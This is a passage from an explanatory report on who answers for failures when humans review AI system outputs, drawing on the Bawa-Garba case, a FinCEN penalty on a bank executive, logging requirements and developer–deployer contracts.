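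Unlike the junior doctor, an AI system has no duty that it could discharge by asking. But the reasoning does apply to the people around it. A nurse who can't read a result and passes it to a doctor has probably done her part, and a doctor who accepts the question has to answer it with proper care.

The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, which didn't involve AI, shows how different forms of answerability can lead to different judgments of the same events. She was a trainee doctor in Leicester in 2011 when a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in her care. She had made serious mistakes, but the hospital was also short of staff and a computer failure had delayed test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. A disciplinary tribunal suspended her, the High Court replaced the suspension with removal from the medical register, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the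 suspension. It accepted that, despite her conviction, the tribunal could consider the hospital's failings when deciding whether she should ever practise again.

Many doctors thought she had taken the blame for the hospital. Jack's parents thought she should never work as a doctor again. A professional should answer for her own judgement, but a court or tribunal can assess that judgement fairly only if it knows the conditions she worked under. If a hospital gives a doctor 40 AI referrals and time to review only 10, the hospital should answer for the other 30.

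### The penalty on a bank executive

Regulators sometimes punish the manager instead of the reviewer. In 2020 FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the bank's violations, including the alert caps and the shortage of investigators.

The four questions about the Austin assistant give a much clearer answer here.

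- **The facts:** two subordinates told LaFontaine that the system was inadequate because of the caps, and he also received the staff's memos about overwork.
- **Time:** the caps lasted for at least five years.
- **Authority:** he was a senior executive, and FinCEN found that he had failed to take sufficient action.
- **A real alternative:** he could have pressed for more investigators or for an end to the caps, as his own staff wanted.

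FinCEN penalised LaFontaine for leaving a known problem in place. Personal penalties may still frighten good people away from compliance jobs, but that would be a more serious problem if FinCEN fined people for missing one suspicious payment.

A compliance officer can also end up taking blame that belongs to the board above him. If he asks for 20 more investigators and the board refuses, the board bears more responsibility than he does. He would be wise to make the request in writing.

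### What logs and contracts must record

None of these rules works well if nobody can find out what happened. A log that contains only the human's answer is worse than it looks, because it is evidence that a person typed "No" but omits everything that might explain why.

| Question afterwards | What the log must contain | In the Austin case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the human know? | The question and pictures exactly as they appeared | The assistant's screen, as well as the car's camera footage |
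| How much time did they have? | When the request arrived, when they opened it and when they answered | How many other requests were waiting |
| What could they have done? | The answers available and any way to pass the case on | Whether "I can't tell" was an option |
| What did the system do with the answer? | Its own estimate before and after, and any check it made | Why the car accepted "No" |
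| What did the organisation already know? | Earlier incidents, warnings and decisions to carry on | The tickets and the district's request |

Waymo says it logs every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle. It declined to give Markey its detailed incident logs and operating manuals, calling them confidential business information. Aurora links each recorded session to the individual assistant, and its safety staff must analyse any crash that happens during one.

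Texas requires commercial operators to have a recording device from which someone can retrieve data after a collision or traffic incident, according to TxDMV's *SB 2807 LE Handout*. The data helps reconstruct what a car in Austin did, but it doesn't necessarily include what someone in Michigan saw.

The revised EU directive gives companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes the product was defective.

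Deployers also need to keep logs long enough for them to be available in a lawsuit. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will generally require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The patient at the start of this section lost her sight after two years. In England she would usually have three years to sue from the date she learned that the practice might be at fault, so a medical practice needs to keep its logs for much longer than six months.

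The contract between developer and deployer should settle the following before the first case arrives:

- who employs and supervises the reviewers
- how many cases the system may defer, and how fast someone must review them
- how quickly each company must tell the other about a fault
- who keeps the logs, and who may see them after an incident
- who pays for which kinds of failure, and with what insurance.

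The AMA opposes "gag clauses", which stop users from talking about flaws or harm to patients, and wants whoever enforces one to be liable for any harm. Its concern is that if a clinic can't warn others about a fault, each of them will discover it only when it affects a patient.

A hospital and a developer can agree which of them will ultimately bear a loss. But under Article 15 of the EU directive, they can't use a contract to take away the patient's right to claim from the developer.
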